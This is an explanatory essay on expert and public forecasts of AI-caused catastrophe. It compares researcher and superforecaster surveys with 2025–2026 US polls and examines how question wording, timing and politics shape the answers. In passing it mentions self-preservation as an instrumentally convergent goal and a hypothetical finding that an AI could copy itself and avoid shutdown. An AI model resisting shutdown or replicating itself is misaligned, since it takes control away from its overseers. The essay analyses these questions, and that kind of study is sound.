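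Not all AI researchers know the arguments about catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, about 10% of those he contacted. Of these, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned participants knew the least about such ideas. The most concerned knew slightly less than others about practical machine learning, so neither group was better informed about both. Field recruited most of his few safety researchers from a single fellowship programme, which makes them a poor sample of their profession.

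Financial interests are harder to correct for because they can bias forecasts in either direction. An employee of an AI company might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make the product seem powerful. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to help develop ways to slow the whole industry, including their own employers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Such statements are decent evidence that insiders are sincere, since a slowdown could cost them money, but insiders could still be wrong about the odds.

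### Whether the format sways experts

In the XPT survey, the public's estimates were drastically lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. Nobody seems to have tested this change on AI experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying to readers of the announcement, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a far smaller effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' 3% estimate by a factor of only a thousand, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

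Kestin and Soares provide an extreme example of how selection and question format might together affect answers. They adapted the 2023 question for people attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, roughly ten times the AI researchers' 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, and the new question told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also had to choose from seven ranges, four of which started at 40% or higher, while a single range covered both 4% and one in a million. Only 10 of the 89 people in the analysis called themselves experts, so the result is a warning about method and weak evidence of expert opinion.

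### Eight weeks of argument

Experts and superforecasters might disagree simply because they haven't heard each other's arguments. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were all experts, recruited through the effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

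Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, debated and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy was tiny.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These changes were small, and arguments between the groups only partly explain them. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

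The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also gave similar chances that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

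The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. Each comparison is a kind of base rate, and without a record of past AI catastrophes, forecasters can't check which applies.

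The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would bring the forecasts of the concerned group and the sceptics closer together. One of the best was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included a halving of the population and widespread misery.

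The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the estimates of 20% and 0.12% don't represent typical expert and superforecaster views. But the study shows that intelligent people can examine the same arguments for weeks and still give estimates more than a hundredfold apart.

### How much the range can rule out

*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists individual estimates of the probability of "doom" from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, though the people listed mean different things by the word. The panels' medians are much closer together. They range from about 2% to 12% for a catastrophe by 2100, and from 0.38% to 3% for extinction in the XPT.

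There is a lot of uncertainty behind those medians. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that about half of the total variance in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement among them and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

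The range of expert forecasts refutes the claims that experts agree AI will probably kill most people and that they regard the danger as science fiction. But the true chance could still be 0.1% or 30%, because the range measures only how much experts disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. Even a century without an AI catastrophe would do little to show whether the chance had been 2% or 12%.

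Some decisions are the same whether the probability of catastrophe is 2% or 12%. A precaution that costs 1% of the damage it would prevent is worth taking at either probability, but one that costs 5% is worth taking only at 12%. Neither group's forecasting record shows which figure to use.

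## How to read polls on AI catastrophe

The XPT's experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and its superforecasters at 0.38%. Polls seem to show a far more frightened public. In a September 2026 poll by Politico and Public First, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival.

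Other polls give a different impression. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey from early that summer in which only 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. But SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a Yahoo News/YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Opinion is unlikely to have halved in eight months and then more than doubled in just over three. The pollsters asked different questions, and only the oldest survey in the table, by Rethink Priorities, asked for a probability.

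| Poll | Date | Sample (US) | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Likelihood, in words | 53% say AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likelihood, in words | 27% say extinction because of AI is likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk, in words | 63% say the risk is at least moderate |
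| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Worry | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | 2–3 June 2023 | 2,407 adults | Probability of extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, mean 26% |

### Worry, likelihood and numbers

Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can truthfully say she is very concerned.

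Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Some people may answer with how much the danger worries them, given how unlikely they think it is, and others with how bad that outcome would be. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. A smaller YouGov (2023) poll that November found 43%. A survey with almost the same wording found 36% at the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* Concern evidently did not rise with the large improvements in AI systems over those twenty months.

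Questions about likelihood come closer to a forecast, but "likely" doesn't reliably mean more than 50%. In 2023, YouGov asked how likely various causes were to wipe out humanity. Nuclear weapons were rated at least somewhat likely to do so by 70% of respondents, and an act of God by 62%, so at least 32% gave both answers. Humanity can be wiped out only once, so the two chances can't both be above 50%. These people either used "somewhat likely" to describe a chance below 50% or were saying what would happen if the event occurred.

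In the same survey, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 25% thought the same of an alien invasion. Some of the 44% may therefore be people who call almost anything likely.

The wording may also explain much of the gap between the Yahoo poll's 53% and The Argument's 27%. A person who expects AI to ruin civilisation but leave survivors could say that it will destroy humanity but not that humanity will go extinct. One poll covered all adults and the other only registered voters, which may have contributed to the gap.

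Some questions about likelihood include a condition. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought such AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who expects good safeguards could agree and still expect things to go well.

When Rethink Priorities asked the public for a number, the mean answer was 26%, far above the median, and the most common answer was about 1%. The researchers estimated that 13% of the public would answer exactly zero. They thought the mean might mislead readers about what most people believed, and recommended showing the distribution of answers.

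Two months earlier, in April, the same organization had asked how likely extinction from AI was, with answers in words instead of percentages, and 66% had chosen "not at all likely". If opinions did not change between the surveys, at least 16% of the public would have called extinction "not at all likely" in April and put its chance at about 15% or more in June. Opinions may have changed, because the June survey was about a new public statement in which AI researchers and executives compared the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. But much of the difference probably comes from asking for percentages instead of words.

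PauseAI, a campaign group, lists a Public First survey in which people in Britain put the chance of human extinction from AI at 9%. The best numerical estimate for Americans is more than three years old and might have been quite different if Rethink Priorities had asked for odds.

### Polls in the weeks after the warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later his colleague Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026).

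Pollsters ask about a danger when it is in the news, which is also when people are most likely to repeat what they have just heard. Public First began interviewing for a Politico poll five days after Coxon resigned. CBS News published a poll on 18 September, and Quinnipiac described its own as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* cited that week's warnings as the reason for looking at public opinion.

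In 2016, only 5% of Britons chose robots or AI as one of up to three most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov (2023) reported that the share rose by ten points in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous and senior figures in AI warned of extinction. The increase may not have come from those warnings, because millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for themselves.

Eleven months before the warnings of September 2026, the Yahoo poll had already found a majority expecting AI to destroy humanity, so the warnings did not create the public's fear. More people had also been naming AI without prompting. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of the danger, surveys about 300 Americans at a time and asks them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in December 2025 and 34%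 later in 2026. A ten-point rise is more than chance would usually produce in samples of that size, though the organization doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. It suspects that the latest rise came from faster AI progress and from widely reported incidents that summer of AI systems behaving badly.

Quinnipiac found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. The September warnings hardly affected this general opinion, though they may have affected people's fear of extinction. To measure that effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before and just after 8 September, as the National Opinion Research Center happened to do when China entered the Korean War.

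The Politico poll limits how many people could simply have been taking AI leaders at their word. About half of respondents thought the leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity believed it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk, at least 13% of the public must have seen one without being convinced that the leaders believed their own warnings. Those people could still have been repeating Coxon or a newspaper, since few members of the public have evidence of their own about whether AI could kill everyone.

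### Liberals, conservatives and new evidence

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. AI systems became far more capable in those three years, and people of all political views could see it. If that evidence alone had changed opinion, conservatives should have become more worried too.

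President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, so conservatives who trust him may have discounted evidence that would otherwise have alarmed them. Liberals had reasons for more concern in both the evidence about the technology and their distrust of Trump's AI policy. If views of Trump affected both groups in this way, the nineteen-point rise among liberals overstates how much people learned from the evidence, and the lack of change among conservatives understates it. The two surveys can't separate these effects, and the mix of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed since 2023.

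The political gap seems recent, and its size depends on the question. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking studied many kinds of concern about AI and found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. In early 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that by late September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Yet in the Politico poll, taken the week before, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Similar shares of both groups thought that outcome almost certain.

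Even when a question's wording stays the same, a change within only one political camp is weak evidence about AI, because it could reflect what people think of the president. A rise among both conservatives and liberals is stronger evidence.

### Slower progress, worse effects

The LEAP panel's eighth survey suggests that the public expects slower AI progress than experts do, so public expectations of catastrophe may not come from a belief in faster progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the answers that AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave to the same questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Two questions used a benchmark from METR, an organization that tests AI models. The benchmark measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, in hours of a human expert's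 work.

| LEAP question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI can do eight-hour software tasks (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest task by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
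| Expect AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

The public expected the slowest progress and was the least hopeful about AI's overall effect, while the superforecasters expected the fastest progress and were the most hopeful. The public's pessimism therefore can't come from expecting powerful AI sooner than the experts do, though a comparison of only three groups doesn't prove that belief in fast progress makes people optimistic.

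The public's forecast for the end of 2026 was probably the furthest from the truth. The question was about the longest task AI would be able to manage by then. When the survey began, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was closest to the public's median of 3 hours, but the record can only rise, and the public's median will stay closest only if the record rises by less than another six minutes before 2027. The superforecasters' 3.5 hours is almost certain to be closest, and may well be too low.

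The public also expected AI to matter less than experts did. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' reached 8.06. A technology that wiped out humanity would surely belong at the top of the scale, so it is hard to believe that a typical person who places AI nearer to credit cards than to electricity also thinks it will probably kill everyone by 2040.

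LEAP's respondents were not the people polled, and a bad effect on relationships or decision-making is far from a catastrophe. Still, the survey suggests that people who tell pollsters they fear AI are mostly expressing a view of how it will affect their lives and who will control it, not forecasting how capable it will soon be.

### Working through the Politico poll

A reader might accept the XPT experts' median estimate of a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, then learn that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The poll's margin of error is small, at 2.2 points, but it covers only chance variation in who was interviewed.

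She should start with the wording. Respondents judged whether AI could eventually destroy humanity, whereas her 3% is for extinction by 2100. Such differences in wording can change the answer a lot. Even the sceptics in the eight-week debate on AI risk gave a 30% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, so one of them could have told Public First that the risk was significant.

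The answers then have to be converted into numbers, and the table shows two ways of doing this, with values chosen for illustration. The low version assumes that people who said "almost certain" were nearly sure that AI could destroy humanity, not that it would. It also assumes that people call the risk "moderate" even if they see only a small chance of everyone dying. The share who saw a very small risk or none comes from Landymore. The 15% who gave no answer are left out.

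| Answer | Share | High version | Low version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 20% |
| Significant | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 26% | 25% | 3% |
| Very small or none | 22% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average | | 39% | 7% |

The middle respondent chose "moderate", so the public's median is 25% in the high version and 3% in the low one. The 3% figure exactly matches the forecast of the XPT's experts, so readers can't tell from the headline whether the public disagrees with the experts at all.

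A forecaster whose own estimate is 3% can combine it with the 15% median from the Rethink Priorities poll, which had the same deadline. If lay errors are three times as large as expert errors and the correlation between them is 0.2, the best weight for the poll is about 0.05. Averaging the two on the log-odds scale with that weight moves her estimate from 3% to 3.3%. If she had started from the superforecasters' 0.38%, she would move to 0.46%.

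The poll's timing is a reason to give it less weight. Public First interviewed people during a week of warnings from Anthropic's staff and its chief executive, so expert opinion probably influenced the answers more than usual. If the correlation is as high as one third, the best weight for the poll is zero.

More generous assumptions don't change her estimate much. With the high version's 25% and a weight of 0.1, which requires the public's errors to be independent of the experts', she would reach 3.8%. If the typical respondent had put the risk at only 1%, a weight of 0.05 would have lowered her estimate to 2.8%. A reasonable result is between 3% and 3.3%, a change far smaller than the disagreement between the experts and superforecasters.

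### The case that the public is right to be alarmed

People can have good reason to be alarmed about extinction even if it is unlikely. A 3% chance of losing 8 billion people amounts to 240 million expected deaths, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 30 million. Anyone who accepts either figure has good reason to tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. On this reading, the 25% who said they were not so concerned or not concerned at all gave the odd answer.

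The public may also be judging how AI companies and governments will behave, which AI expertise doesn't cover. Whether a catastrophe happens depends partly on how those companies act when caution would cost them money, and on whether governments restrain them. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Most adults have watched companies and governments handle other dangerous products, and people who expect slow progress but bad results could be reasoning from that experience. Coxon's complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI supports them. But it is unclear how much this adds to expert forecasts, since experts can read about corporate misconduct too.

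Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the fear either. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. The fear also doesn't seem to be simple dislike of the products, since 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo poll found them at least somewhat helpful.

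These comparisons have weaknesses. People who follow AI closely also read more warnings about it, and people who say they know a great deal about it may be wrong. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about any technology ending the human race, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, compared with 41% of the public, so working in the industry evidently made little difference.

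Josh Marshall, editor of the political news site Talking Points Memo, wrote in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) that we should not assume majority opinion is "a good proxy for reality" on this question. That is a fair comment on the odds, but the experts' figures are high enough to justify alarm.

### What the public wants

Few voters treat the danger as a priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About 2% of voters thought extinction likely and named AI, while 25% thought it likely but did not name AI. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly more than the 5% or 6% of other voters who did. The poll predates the September warnings, and priorities may have changed since.

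People also fear more than a machine escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

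Polls show public demand for AI regulation much more clearly than they show how likely people think catastrophe is. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new government rules for AI, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

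This demand is older than the September warnings. In December 2025, Fox News found that eight in ten voters preferred developing AI carefully over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys from February to July 2026, which used a panel recruited by random sampling instead of volunteers. The center reported that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little.

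Support for halting AI development depends on which other options a poll offers. In Public First's poll for Politico, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Many of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.
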